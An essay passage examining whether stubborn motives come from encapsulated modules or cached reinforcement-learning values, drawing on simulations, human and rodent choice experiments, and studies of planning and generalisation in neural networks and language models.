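There is some evidence that people are partly like this. Jensen reports that people doing a simple task with two decisions in sequence adapted more readily when the rewards changed than when the connections between the stages did.

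A learner may not adjust even to news about rewards. Jensen simulated an agent that had learned to turn right at a junction for a moderate reward, then placed a large reward in a corner off to the left. The agent's old behaviour rarely took it to that corner, even after a left turn, so its stored predictions of where it would go gave the corner almost no weight, and it kept turning right. To value the new reward properly, the agent would have had to predict its visits under a different way of behaving.

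Sargent, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *Temporally Extended Successor Representations*, tested several learners on mazes in which the goal moved. Each agent had 10,000 episodes with the goal in one place and 10,000 with it in another, and the test was repeated 50 times from different random starts. After the move, agents with successor representations changed their behaviour sharply within a few episodes, whereas the model-free agents went on adjusting for much longer. Nobody told the agents about the move, however, so they had to find the new goal by exploring, and the model-free agents' earlier learning kept sending them back to the old one. In the hardest maze, the ordinary successor agent did not on average find the best route within the 10,000 episodes either. The fastest learner combined a successor representation with the ability to repeat an action for several steps, which took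 it further from the old route, so its advantage came partly from how it explored.

Policy-gradient methods may store less than Q-learning does. They adjust the weights of a neural network, written θ, so that it directly outputs a probability for each action. In the original method, REINFORCE, the adjustment for a single choice is

change in θ ∝ R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in situation s, R is the total reward that followed, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of weight change that makes that action more probable. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Actions that preceded a large reward become much more likely, and actions that preceded a loss become less likely. The method does not require the network to represent the outcome, or even to estimate how good the action is. Developers use methods of this family to train language models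 by reinforcement learning.

In the plain version, if a press brings a reward of 0, the whole right-hand side is 0 and the agent learns nothing from the press. An agent that presses 90 per cent of the time and stops getting food would keep pressing at that rate until it happened to leave the lever and receive its 0.2. Practical versions subtract the reward that the agent expected, so a press that brings less than expected makes pressing less likely. The expected reward comes from a separate estimate, the critic, which is used to train the policy but not to choose actions.

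A policy of this kind can be harder to change with news than a cached value. The model-free agent at the lever has a cached value of 1 that it could compare with the reported −1. A trained tendency to press is not an estimate, so the report cannot contradict it. But policy-gradient training can still produce an agent that uses news. It reinforces whatever computation leads to good choices, so if training often rewarded the agent for using reports about food, the network could learn to use them, just as some networks learn to plan.

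### Habits without a designer

Daw and colleagues gave their agent a cache and a search engine and asked when each should be in control. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) ask whether learning itself could produce this division. They start from the principle from information theory that the best account of past data takes the fewest bits to write down, counting both the general rule and its exceptions. Someone describing a neighbour's breakfasts might write "toast" and list the days when it was something else. A rule that covered every case would be long, and a very crude rule would need a long list of exceptions.

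Applied to an agent's own behaviour, this gives the quantity that their agent tries to maximise:

E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

E[R] is the expected reward. The default policy, π₀, is a simplified version of the agent's behaviour, and the control policy, π, determines what the agent actually does. L(π₀) is the length of the default's description, and L(π | π₀) is the extra information needed to describe the actual behaviour once the default is known. The number λ sets how much brevity matters compared with reward.

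Two recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one step to the next, produce the two policies. They have the same size and structure and receive the same inputs. The default network is trained to imitate the control network, and random noise in the default network's connections limits how much information they can carry. The control network learns from reward but is penalized for departing from the default policy.

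The penalty is meant to help with new tasks. The researchers trained an agent to find its way around a grid of four rooms, with goals on alternate squares, like one colour on a chessboard. After 40,000 episodes they moved the goals to the other colour. The agent then found the shortest routes in fewer attempts than an agent without the pressure for a simple default.

The researchers then looked for phenomena that psychologists explain with two systems. In another version of the navigation task, a cue showed the agent which of two goals was active, and one of them was active in 90 per cent of episodes. After training, only the control network represented the current goal. When the researchers removed that network and let the default act alone, the agent went to the frequent goal whatever the cue showed. People with damage to the prefrontal cortex similarly head for familiar places by mistake.

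The Stroop task produced the same division. People easily read the word "red" when it is printed in blue, but naming the ink colour takes effort because reading interferes. The simulated agent saw four word-reading trials for every colour-naming trial, and its default network came to use only the word, ignoring the colour and the instruction. The control network overrode it mainly when the agent had to name a colour that conflicted with the word, and the agent was slower on those trials, as people are. Given a choice, the agent also preferred sets of trials with fewer conflicts.

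A third task came from research on reward learning. The agent chose between two actions. Each usually led to a different one of two places but sometimes to the other, and one place gave rewards far more often. When an action leads to a reward by the less likely route, a model-free learner tends to repeat it, while a model-based learner tends to switch to the other action, which is more likely to lead back to the same place. At some settings of the penalties, the control network behaved in the model-based way and the default in the model-free way. At most of the settings that Moskovitz and colleagues tried, the patterns were mixed. Human results in this task are usually mixed as well, which supports the theory as a description of people, but it also means that compression does not reliably produce two cleanly separate systems.

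The simulation closest to stubborn motivation also used a lever. At first, pressing it brought a reward of 1 half the time, while the alternative, called leisure, always brought 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 of these trials, pressing brought nothing for the next 750. The longer the agent had trained with the reward, the more likely it was to still press at the end, and removing the default network reduced this persistence. The theory also covers rules of thumb. In a task where the agent compared two options on several features, it decided by a single feature when the penalty for leaving the default was high. When the penalty was lower, it weighed all the features. The default network still favoured the single-feature shortcut, but this did not affect the choice.

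The objective explains why an agent might press a lever that gives no reward. Suppose the default presses with probability 0.9, pressing is worth 0 and leisure is worth 0.1. With the researchers' departure penalty weight of 0.1, the control policy that does best on the objective still presses about 77 per cent of the time. This figure comes from multiplying each default probability by e raised to the power of the action's value divided by the penalty weight, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The agent's values for both actions are correct, but it presses because the penalty for departing from the default is larger than the 0.1 it would gain. As the default learns from the new behaviour, the agent gradually stops pressing. If leisure were worth 1, the agent would almost never press, even at the start.

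This mechanism differs from both encapsulation and caching. The relevant fact has reached the system that chooses and has slightly affected the choice, but it has to outweigh the disincentive to act out of character. The mechanism would produce stubborn behaviour mostly where little is at stake.

The default network receives the goal cue on every step and still does not use it, so a process can be insensitive to a fact even when it has access to it. In earlier AI systems of this type, designers gave the two policies different information, but here the difference comes from training. That weakens the argument from divided minds, which infers separately evolved modules from stubborn habits. It also weakens the hope that an AI would lack habits simply because nobody built modules into it. Moskovitz and colleagues add that they favour simplicity because it helps an agent to generalise, not as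 a concession to limited hardware, so an AI with plenty of computing power might still benefit from a compressed default.

But the researchers did build in two networks, with the noise in only one of them, and nothing in the simulations indicates that a single network would divide itself in this way. The model also reproduces the direction of effects in human and animal data, but not their size. Finally, no simulation tests what happens when the agent learns a fact separately from acting on it. In the lever task, the agent has 750 trials to discover that pressing is no longer worthwhile, so its persistence is slow learning from experience. The task is therefore closer to the omission experiments with rats than to the revaluation test.

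### Many motives and little time

An older argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on learning. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected that computer programs could not be thinking as people do, partly because human thought is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He assumed that the central nervous system does only a few things at a time, and argued that such a system can have many goals if it deals with them in turn. It drops a goal when it has achieved it, reached a good enough result, spent too long on it, or tried all its methods without success.

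Taking turns works only if nothing is urgent. A person absorbed in a proof when the curtains catch fire cannot finish the proof first. Simon concluded that the system needs an interrupt mechanism that keeps monitoring more or less continuously while the main work proceeds and can set that work aside. He listed three kinds of trigger: sudden events in the surroundings, bodily needs such as hunger, and associations in memory that arouse anxiety. He argued that such a mechanism has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion.

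Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, applied the idea to machines. They describe emotions as the result of interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions, in which the real or imagined fulfilment or violation of one motive can disturb processes that other motives started. Sloman's later summary, which credits the key idea to Simon, is that an intelligent agent with limited resources and many changing motives, in a world it can't fully predict, needs mechanisms that, as a side effect, can produce emotional states. To feel the emotions, the agent would also need mechanisms for monitoring itself.

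Sloman and Croucher's argument conflicts with McCarthy's expectation that a robot would have human-like emotions only if someone chose to build them in. If they are right, a designer who gave a robot several goals, a limited processor and a way to handle emergencies would get something like emotion without intending it. The argument also applies to a unified AI, provided it has more to attend to than it can think about.

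The theory supports interruption better than it supports recalcitrance. A process that must watch for danger constantly and quickly cannot consult everything the agent knows, so it will sometimes raise an alarm about something the agent knows to be harmless, as when a sudden noise from the wing alarms a passenger. But once the alarm has the agent's attention, the agent can use its knowledge to cancel it, and neither Simon's two requirements nor the argument about limited resources prevents this. To explain a fear that lasts the whole flight, the theory would need an alarm that the agent cannot switch off by thinking. There might be a reason to build one, since an agent that could dismiss any alarm by reasoning could also dismiss a correct one. But that would be a reason to choose a particular design, and an engineer could decide against it.

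### Recomputing when the news arrives

The claim that any learner trained by reward will have stubborn motives is too strong. Jensen's model-based agent also learns from reward, since it has to find out where the rewards are. When the goal on the grid moved and Jensen updated the agent's reward function to match, the agent quickly changed its route. An agent like this can be slow or have a mistaken model, but it does not act on an old conclusion after learning that the premise is false.

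The theories explain when an agent that caches should use a cached value, and a good agent could take news into account in deciding that. In the simulations by Daw and colleagues, devaluing the food lowered the tree-search estimate but did not stop the agent from trusting the cache. But an agent could treat a report that the food had gone bad as a reason to distrust the cached value of pressing, and use tree search instead. Daw and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in rats. When a rat tastes a devalued food, its tree-search system becomes more certain of the food's value and so more likely to take control. They predict that a rat with a disabled caching system would not need to taste the food for the devaluation to affect its choice.

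The penalty in the compression theory is also adjustable. Moskovitz and colleagues write that an agent could compress its behaviour under a strict constraint, without trading reward for brevity. They say compression would then no longer change what the agent does, and they leave open whether there is a good justification for letting it do so.

The harder problem is finding which stored values a piece of news affects. This is trivial with one lever, but an agent that has learned thousands of actions might have hundreds that were good only because they eventually led to that food, and nothing in the cached values would show which ones. The agent could find them by running its model forward from every situation it has a value for, but caching was supposed to avoid that computation. It could record which outcomes each value depends on, which would take more storage. Or it could search only when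 a choice is important enough and otherwise rely on the cache, in which case stale values would last longest in small, routine decisions.

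## Whether stubborn human motives are really cut off from knowledge

The first premise is that facts fail to change certain human motives because they never reach the subsystems that produce those motives. The usual argument for it compares emotions with illusions such as Müller-Lyer's, which persist even in people who know they are illusions. Pendoley (2023) argues in *Stubborn emotions, stubborn beliefs* that the comparison fails. Pendoley is defending cognitivism, the view that an emotion includes a judgement, but the objections apply just as well to the first premise.

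### Yielding emotions and stubborn beliefs

The Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal after we measure them, but knowledge often removes emotions. A student who is sure she has failed an exam stops being afraid when she learns that she passed. Someone angry with a friend for stealing his car may stay angry for a while after finding out that nobody took it, but often he calms down or even feels relieved. This would be hard to explain if emotions were generally cut off from beliefs.

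Beliefs can be as stubborn as emotions. In a 1994 experiment that Pendoley describes, the psychologists Johnson and Seifert gave people a series of invented news reports about a warehouse fire. The fifth report said that the room where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. People read a correction either immediately afterwards or at the end of the series. More than 90 per cent remembered the correction and said they accepted it, but 90 per cent still relied on the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They had no personal stake in the warehouse, so emotion probably doesn't explain this.

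These readers may not have noticed that they were contradicting themselves, whereas a passenger who is afraid of flying usually knows that her fear and her belief conflict. So Pendoley turns to a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Batson. Participants read an article, supposedly suppressed at the request of church leaders, reporting proof that the New Testament's writers knew Jesus was not the son of God. Some participants who had believed in Jesus's divinity said they accepted the article, yet their original belief became stronger. They reported both attitudes in quick succession, so Pendoley thinks they were aware of the conflict.

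This second result is much less secure. It is an example of the backfire effect, in which contrary evidence strengthens a belief. Some recent studies have found this effect only in narrow conditions or not at all. Some of Batson's readers may also have been affirming their loyalty rather than reporting a change in belief. Pendoley replies that beliefs need only persist to count as stubborn, and that researchers have repeatedly confirmed a milder effect, in which people judge evidence to be stronger when it agrees with them. But people can have that bias without realising it, so it doesn't show that they knowingly hold on to a belief they reject.

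Gertler, in *Rational Agency and the Struggle to Believe What Your Reasons Dictate*, describes a tennis player who makes a detour on the way to an important match to fetch his lucky socks. He blames some past defeats on not having worn them, though he knows that his record doesn't support the superstition and wishes he could be rid of it. Gertler calls such attitudes recalcitrant beliefs. They influence reasoning and behaviour, resist contrary evidence, and clash with judgements that the person readily affirms. Gertler leaves open whether they are strictly beliefs. Some philosophers would say they are not, because a belief must fit with the person's other beliefs. Pendoley replies that a belief can fail to meet this standard and still be a belief, just as a blurred view of a room is still a case of seeing it.

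Some conflicts between fear and belief may not be irrational. In Pendoley's example, a woman has just checked the knobs on her stove and believes they are off. She also knows that people sometimes make mistakes when they check, and she once came home to find the gas on. She has reason to believe the stove is off and some reason to fear that it isn't. Her fear persists because it responds to these other things she knows.

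Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that a separate system produces the emotion. The division could instead lie within belief itself, and some philosophers hold that people store beliefs in separate fragments, so that a belief in one doesn't always affect the others. But this would not help the argument about AI, which rests on the hope that an AI would consist only of reasoning and belief, the part of the mind Fodor considered unencapsulated. If stubbornness arises there too, removing the modules would not remove it.

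The warehouse result also looks rather like caching. A reader who has worked out that gas cylinders made the fire worse may store that conclusion without a link to the report it came from, so the conclusion remains after the report is corrected.

### Closed at the moment, open over time

Defenders of encapsulation can accept most of this, because they need not claim that every emotion is insulated from belief. Majeed notes that Griffiths himself described a second, slower way of triggering emotions, which beliefs can influence. The student's relief would come by this slower route, while a flash of fear at a dog would come by the quick one. Insulation can also be partial, as iCog proposes. A mechanism may also be unaffected by a person's beliefs while it responds, but change over months.

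Gertler's main example fits this reply well, although Gertler uses it to argue about responsibility. Diane finds the arguments against free will convincing and concludes that nobody deserves blame. She then sees an oil executive leave his parked SUV, feels a surge of indignation and scratches the car with her keys, thinking he deserves it. She later recognises the conflict and takes up mindfulness meditation, in which she practises observing her feelings with detachment. Eventually she stops feeling moral indignation. The arguments had no effect on her anger when it arose, and helped to end it only by giving her a reason to start a long course of training.

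However, if we reply by assigning every emotion that yields to belief to the slow route and every other emotion to the quick route, nothing could count against the theory. It needs independent evidence that the quick route exists. The best candidate is still Öhman and Hugdahl's experiment, in which telling volunteers that the shocks were over stopped their reactions to neutral pictures but not to pictures of snakes and spiders.

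A more serious difficulty is that a cached value, like a module, doesn't reflect a new fact at the moment of choice and changes later with experience. Diane's indignation could be either a module that adjusts slowly or a stored response that needs retraining. The two accounts are easier to tell apart if a stored response can change just because the person learns something new, without fresh experience of its consequences. Experiments on human choice have tested whether this happens.

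### Choosing in two stages

The main tool for these experiments is the two-step task, which Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011) to separate model-based from model-free choice. Moskovitz's simulated agent showed mixed patterns in this kind of task. On each trial, a volunteer picked one of two Tibetan characters, which were meaningless to them. Each character led to one of two coloured screens 70 per cent of the time and to the other 30 per cent of the time. The screen offered two more options, and the chosen one either paid money or didn't. The chances of payment for the four final options drifted between 25 and 75 per cent, so the volunteers had to keep learning. The researchers told the volunteers that the links between characters and screens would not change, but left them to find out which character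 usually led where.

Suppose the left character leads to the pink screen 70% of the time and to blue otherwise, the right character does the reverse, and the best option on each screen seems to win half the time. Both characters are worth 0.5. The volunteer picks left, lands on blue by the rare route, and wins. With a learning rate of 0.2, a model-free learner raises the cached value of left from 0.5 to 0.6 and picks left again. A model-based learner instead raises its estimate of the blue screen to 0.6. Left is now worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.53, and right is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.57, so the model-based learner switches to right, which is more likely to lead back to blue.

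The two learners choose differently only after the rare route. After the common route, both would pick left again if they had won and switch if they had lost.

The 17 volunteers used both methods over about 200 trials each. As a group, they were more likely to repeat a choice after a win, but the route also affected whether they repeated it. In a fitted model that blended the two kinds of value, the typical volunteer gave 61 per cent of the weight to model-free values and 39 per cent to model-based ones. The blend explained the choices better than either method alone. People also tended to repeat their previous choice whether or not it had won, which neither method predicts.

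The volunteers therefore used only part of the information they had about the task. Nobody was frightened, and the stakes were small sums of money, which suggests that people ordinarily fail to use some of what they know when they make choices, and that this doesn't require a special mechanism for fear.

We can learn less from the size of the mixture, because the original task gives people little reason to plan. Some of the apparent model-free behaviour may therefore have been a sensible way to save effort. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) draws on a later version of the task that rewards planning more. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) raises the possibility that a person who plans in whole sequences, such as "left, then the upper picture", could look model-free in this task without having any cached values.

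The volunteers made their choices in a brain scanner. Neuroscientists commonly link activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, to the error r − Q(a) in the model-free rule. If a separate model-free system produces that signal, the signal should not depend on which character usually leads to which screen, even in people whose choices take this into account. Surprisingly, the activity reflected both model-free and model-based predictions, and it reflected model-based predictions more strongly in volunteers whose choices relied more on the model. Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain may use model-based predictions to train model-free habits, so that a habit could store the results of planning. They also warn that the scanner measures blood flow, which has several causes, so the two kinds of prediction might come from different cells.

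### Knowledge reaching the stored values

If a planner does train the cache, then learning a fact in one setting could change a habit formed in another. Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) tested this in a four-phase experiment in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making*. In the first phase, people learned that option A led to a green screen and option B to a blue one, with no money involved. In the second, they chose only between A and B, and A paid more. In the third, they chose only on the coloured screens, and learned that the blue screen, which B led to, paid far more than anything else. In the fourth, they chose between A and B again, but didn't go on to the screens or see what they had earned until the end.

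A purely model-free learner would stay with A. It never experienced B followed by the large payments, so the cached value of B never rose. A purely model-based learner would also stay with A, because the fourth phase ended after the first choice and A still paid more for that choice. But if people mentally replayed the earlier steps during the third phase, as a Dyna agent does, imagining B followed by the generous screen would raise B's cached value, and they would move towards B in the fourth phase.

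People moved towards B, but they moved less if they had to do a demanding second task during the third phase, so thinking seems to have changed the stored values. Further experiments varied the number of choices in the third phase, added a rest before the fourth, and moved the second task to the fourth phase, to check whether people were simply planning at the end. Gershman and colleagues conclude that the results together fit an agent in which the model-free system controls behaviour and the model-based system trains it between choices. They say they have ruled out only the most obvious versions of the competing theories, and that other versions might also explain the findings.

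Moving towards B was also a mistake, because in the final phase B no longer led anywhere and paid less. The new knowledge had changed the cached value, but the value didn't include the condition that made the knowledge relevant. People then acted on the updated habit when the old one would have served them better.

Moran, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Retrospective model-based inference guides model-free credit assignment*, looked for the same exchange by testing whether reasoning about what has just happened affects which habit gets the credit for a reward. Forty people explored an imaginary castle with four objects, such as a key and a stove. Each object opened two of the castle's four rooms, and each room might contain treasure. Suppose the key opens the green and brown rooms and the stove opens the green and blue ones. A person uses the key, finds treasure in the green room, and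 must then choose between the key and the stove. Both open the green room, so the treasure gives a planner no reason to prefer the key, but a model-free learner credits the key. People chose the key more often after such a find, so they were relying partly on cached values. Other trials showed that they also used their knowledge of the rooms to plan.

On every third trial, the person chose a pair of objects, and an invisible ghost picked one of the two to use. If the pair was the key and the stove, the green room opened first, which did not show which object the ghost had picked. The second room then revealed the ghost's choice, since only the key opens the brown room. The person had to work this out from what they knew of the castle.

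Treasure in the second room made people about 16 percentage points more likely to choose the ghost's object later, and about 9 points more likely to choose the rejected object, which had nothing to do with the room. So the inference guided how people assigned credit, but imperfectly. Credit for treasure in the first room also went mainly to the ghost's object, though that result was only just statistically significant. Nobody could have known which object the ghost had picked when the first room opened, so the brain must have assigned at least some of the credit after the second room opened. People who relied more on planning tended to be more precise about which object they credited.

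Later studies support this exchange between model-based and model-free learning. *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values* (2022) reports signs of it in people's ratings of the options, even where their choices did not show it. After each outcome, the participants may have worked out what they should have done. Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021), in *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, link the process to dopamine, the chemical that brain cells use to signal errors in predicting reward.

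Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine in rats as they learned links between neutral cues and links between cues and reward. Dopamine release followed errors in predicting both the neutral cues and the reward. In the final test, dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum, reflected a value the rats had inferred. A signal long associated with model-free learning thus seems to depend on what the animal knows about its surroundings.

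These results weigh against a strict reading of the first premise. In people, knowledge reaches stored values, though this takes time and effort, and some of it reaches the wrong ones. But the experiments used pictures, treasure and small payments. A fear of dogs that began in childhood may be much harder to change by thinking, and none of these studies tested a fear like that.

### A teaching signal for repetition

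The best recent evidence for separate training comes from mice. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to go to a left or right port depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or mostly low. They measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the ventral part, dopamine responded to reward. In the tail, at the back, it rose when the mouse moved toward the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and it didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than the mouse expected.

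The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned the task, so it was not simply a record of movement. Greenstreet and colleagues interpret it as an action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly it expected to take that action in that situation. If a mouse goes left after a high tone and its expectation of doing so was only 0.2, the error is 0.8. After many repetitions, the expectation might be 0.95 and the error 0.05. When the researchers replaced a familiar tone with unfamiliar noise, the signal grew again. When they artificially triggered dopamine release in the tail as mice made a choice, the mice gradually became more likely to repeat that choice after similar sounds. The release didn't seem to be pleasant or unpleasant in itself.

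Such a signal teaches an animal to repeat whatever it did before in the same situation, good or bad. A computer model that learned only from this signal never mastered the task, because it began by choosing at random and kept doing so. But when Greenstreet and colleagues combined it with a learner driven by reward, the combined model learned faster than the reward learner alone. In a version where the reward learner's influence on actions weakened as its errors became small, the repetition system gradually took over. The mice showed a similar pattern. Switching off cells in the tail made little difference early in training, but the effects grew once the mice were choosing correctly more than about 65 per cent of the time.

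This is close to what the first premise describes, because one brain region learns from its own signal, and that signal carries no information about worth. A habit stored there includes no value for the food that bad news could lower. Such habits can also last a long time. Greenstreet and colleagues cite work on the corresponding region, the tail of the caudate, in which learned links between a stimulus and an action survived more than 100 days without reward.

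The separation is only partial. The repetition system learns from actions that the animal first took because they were rewarded, so it stores what the reward system once favored. If knowledge led the animal to act differently often enough, the same signal would presumably make the new action habitual. Greenstreet and colleagues' theory predicts that such habits would survive devaluation, but they did not devalue the reward to see whether the trained mice kept going to its port.

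The tail may also matter for fear. Other laboratories have found that dopamine there responds to threats such as puffs of air and loud sounds, and Greenstreet and colleagues saw threat responses in their own mice. Separate groups of dopamine cells may carry the two signals. If so, the mouse brain has a threat pathway that doesn't depend on reward, which is closer to Öhman and Mineka's fear module than anything in the two-step task.

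The same takeover is harder to find in people. De Wit and colleagues tried to create habits by overtraining volunteers and failed. Daw and colleagues saw no significant drift towards habit in the two-step task, but its changing rewards were meant to keep people planning. People may still have such a system, because a laboratory can offer only a few days of practice, while someone who smokes after every meal may have done so for 20 years. The two-step volunteers also tended to repeat their last choice regardless of reward, as a repetition signal would make them do. But it is too early to assume that the clean division seen in rats and mice explains stubborn motives in people.

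### Old values in the way a choice is framed

All of these accounts look for the stubborn motive in something that pushes towards one option and away from another. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz argues that values can also survive in how a person divides up the options. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha rejects the rule that separates meat from dairy, and her feelings and conversation fit her new beliefs. But when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. She also still thinks of the day as beginning at sunset and plans her week around the Sabbath.

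In reinforcement learning, a learner's state space is how it divides the world into situations and actions. Every cached value and every prediction in a model is for some item in that division. Asking "meat or dairy?" can lead Masha to a different meal than asking "spicy or mild?", even if her preferences are the same. Her upbringing therefore still affects what she does, although she no longer scores keeping the rules more highly.

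The evidence for this is indirect. Studies of how people divide a stream of events find that most people agree on many of the boundaries, such as going indoors, but that background matters too. In one study, French speakers watching videos marked a new event when a moving figure changed direction, whereas German speakers tended not to, which matches how the two languages describe motion. So people seem to acquire their divisions from sources other than their present goals. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether these boundaries continue to reflect values a person has abandoned. She expects that they do because people store the boundaries in memory, which doesn't always update promptly when new information arrives, as the warehouse readers showed. Redrawing the boundaries after every change of mind would also take a lot of work, since the person would have to translate everything already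 learned into the new scheme.

Someone could reply that Masha's question is left over from her old values and is no longer something she values. Aronowitz rejects this view. She says that if a designer chose an agent's divisions to serve its rewards, the divisions would only reflect what the agent values. Human divisions have their own causes and carry information about values that a person's present rewards don't contain, so she counts them as part of what the person values. On her view, Masha is ambivalent and could resolve this by changing either side of the conflict. The argument depends on how broadly one uses the word "value", and a critic could accept all the psychology while describing Masha as a committed atheist with old habits of thought.

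Either way, Masha's former religion still affects her lunch through the question "meat or dairy?", and no fact she learns can show a question to be false. The effect isn't a module, because nothing prevents her from using what she knows when she thinks about lunch. It isn't a cached value either, because she has no outdated score for her knowledge to correct. She could be a unified reasoner who uses everything she knows in each choice, and still be choosing among options that come from her former religion.

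## How unified artificial learners turn out to be

The second premise requires that an AI be able to use anything it knows in any choice, as Masha may already be able to. The model-free learner in the lever examples could not use the report about the food, which seems to count against the premise. But most current systems are neural networks, and a trained network can follow a procedure that differs from the rule used to train it.

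### What a model-free rule can build

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, demonstrated the difference with a small recurrent network. They trained it with a policy-gradient method, which did not require it to predict where an action leads. At each step the network received its last action and the resulting reward. Training ran through many short episodes, with the details of the task changing between them. The researchers then froze the weights, so the network could adapt to a new episode only through its activity.

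One of the tasks was a version of the two-step task that favours planning more than the original does. One action led to the first of two places 75 per cent of the time and to the second otherwise, and the other action did the reverse. One place gave a reward 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. The researchers chose the better place at random for each episode but never changed the odds of each action leading to each place. Once an agent knows which place is better, the action more likely to lead there earns a reward 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70 per cent, of the time, and the other action does so 30 per cent of the time.

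Wang and colleagues analysed the network's choices as Daw and colleagues had analysed people's. The volunteers had shown a mixture of model-free and model-based choice, but the network showed only the model-based pattern, although its training was model-free. When the researchers removed the reward from its input, it did no better than chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (Botvinick, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes two kinds of learning in such networks. Slow changes to the weights produce a second, faster learning procedure in the network's activity.

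The faster procedure can be sophisticated. Another network chose between slot machines whose odds shifted slowly in some episodes and quickly in others, and it adjusted its choices faster when the odds shifted quickly. Training had produced a network that set its own learning rate, whereas in the lever example the designer's choice of α determined how long a stale value lasted.

But Wang and colleagues warn that the two-step result may not be planning. A model-free learner can produce the same pattern if it divides up its situations in the right way, and they suspect that their network does this. Suppose the learner's situation at each first choice includes the last place it visited and whether it was rewarded there. It then needs only four rules, such as "after a reward in the first place, take the first action" and "after no reward there, take the second". These trained responses match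 planning only because the actions always lead to the same places. If someone swapped the links between actions and places, all four rules would be wrong, while a planner told of the swap would choose correctly at once.

The slot machine experiments also show how training can leave an assumption in the weights. Some networks trained on pairs of machines in which the odds of one determined the odds of the other, so that if the first paid 75 per cent of the time, the second paid 25. These networks did better on such pairs than networks trained on unrelated machines, but worse on unrelated machines, apparently because they still relied on the link. With their weights frozen, they could learn new odds in each episode but could not learn that the machines were no longer linked.

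The evidence of planning is stronger for a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid, and one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Earlier research had found that one kind of model-free network played as if it planned, and played better when it had extra time to compute before moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside one of these networks.

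They first trained simple classifiers on the network's activity. For each square of the grid, one classifier predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Both did much better than classifiers that saw only the board. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a short route turned out to be blocked, the network sometimes abandoned it and found a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate during the wait.

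A classifier can pick up a pattern that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the network's activity directly. They designed puzzles in which the network normally took a short path instead of a long one. They then added the pattern for "never step here" to the squares on the short path, and the pattern for stepping onto the long path to its first square. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the network solved the puzzle by the long path 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for random patterns of similar strength. Redirecting a box in the same layer worked 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent for random patterns. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2 per cent compared with 31.5 per cent.

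The network also formed plans in puzzles unlike those in its training, including some in which walls appeared and disappeared. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a network with a different design, but they leave open whether model-free agents generally learn to plan.

Model-free training therefore doesn't have to leave an agent with stale values. If the training tasks are so varied that no stored response would work, the network may earn the most reward by learning to work out the consequences of its actions each time. This considerably weakens the argument from caching, at least for facts about means. A Sokoban network that planned in this way would not keep pushing a box down a corridor after a wall had blocked the way.

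But training has fixed the goal of the planning in the weights. The network sees only the board, so nobody could tell it that a filled target had become worthless. It would keep solving puzzles until further training changed it.

### Facts in the prompt and facts in the weights

People can give a language model any fact they can write down by putting it in the prompt. The model can also acquire a fact through fine-tuning, which is further training that changes its weights. A unified reasoner should be able to use the fact equally well either way.

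*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The material included one-sentence descriptions of invented celebrities, for instance that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". For some celebrities, the name always came before the description. The test gave the description of one of these celebrities and asked the model to choose from four names. With all the sentences in the prompt, the model chose correctly almost every time. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing. It always picked names that had come after a description in training, regardless of the question.

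In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", a failure they called the reversal curse. This wording is imprecise, because "Anna is Tom's mother" does not reverse to "Tom is Anna's mother". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) defines success more carefully. After learning that A has some relation to B, the model can name A when given B and the inverse relation.

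Newer models still fail the test after ordinary fine-tuning. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found accuracy near zero in Gemma 3, a small open model that Google released in 2025, even though the training data gave many other facts in both directions. Training the model to write each full sentence after seeing a copy with some words blanked out raised accuracy to 45 per cent on the invented celebrities and 16.7 per cent on comparisons between nonsense words. Accuracy went back to zero if the blanks never covered the name that the test would ask for.

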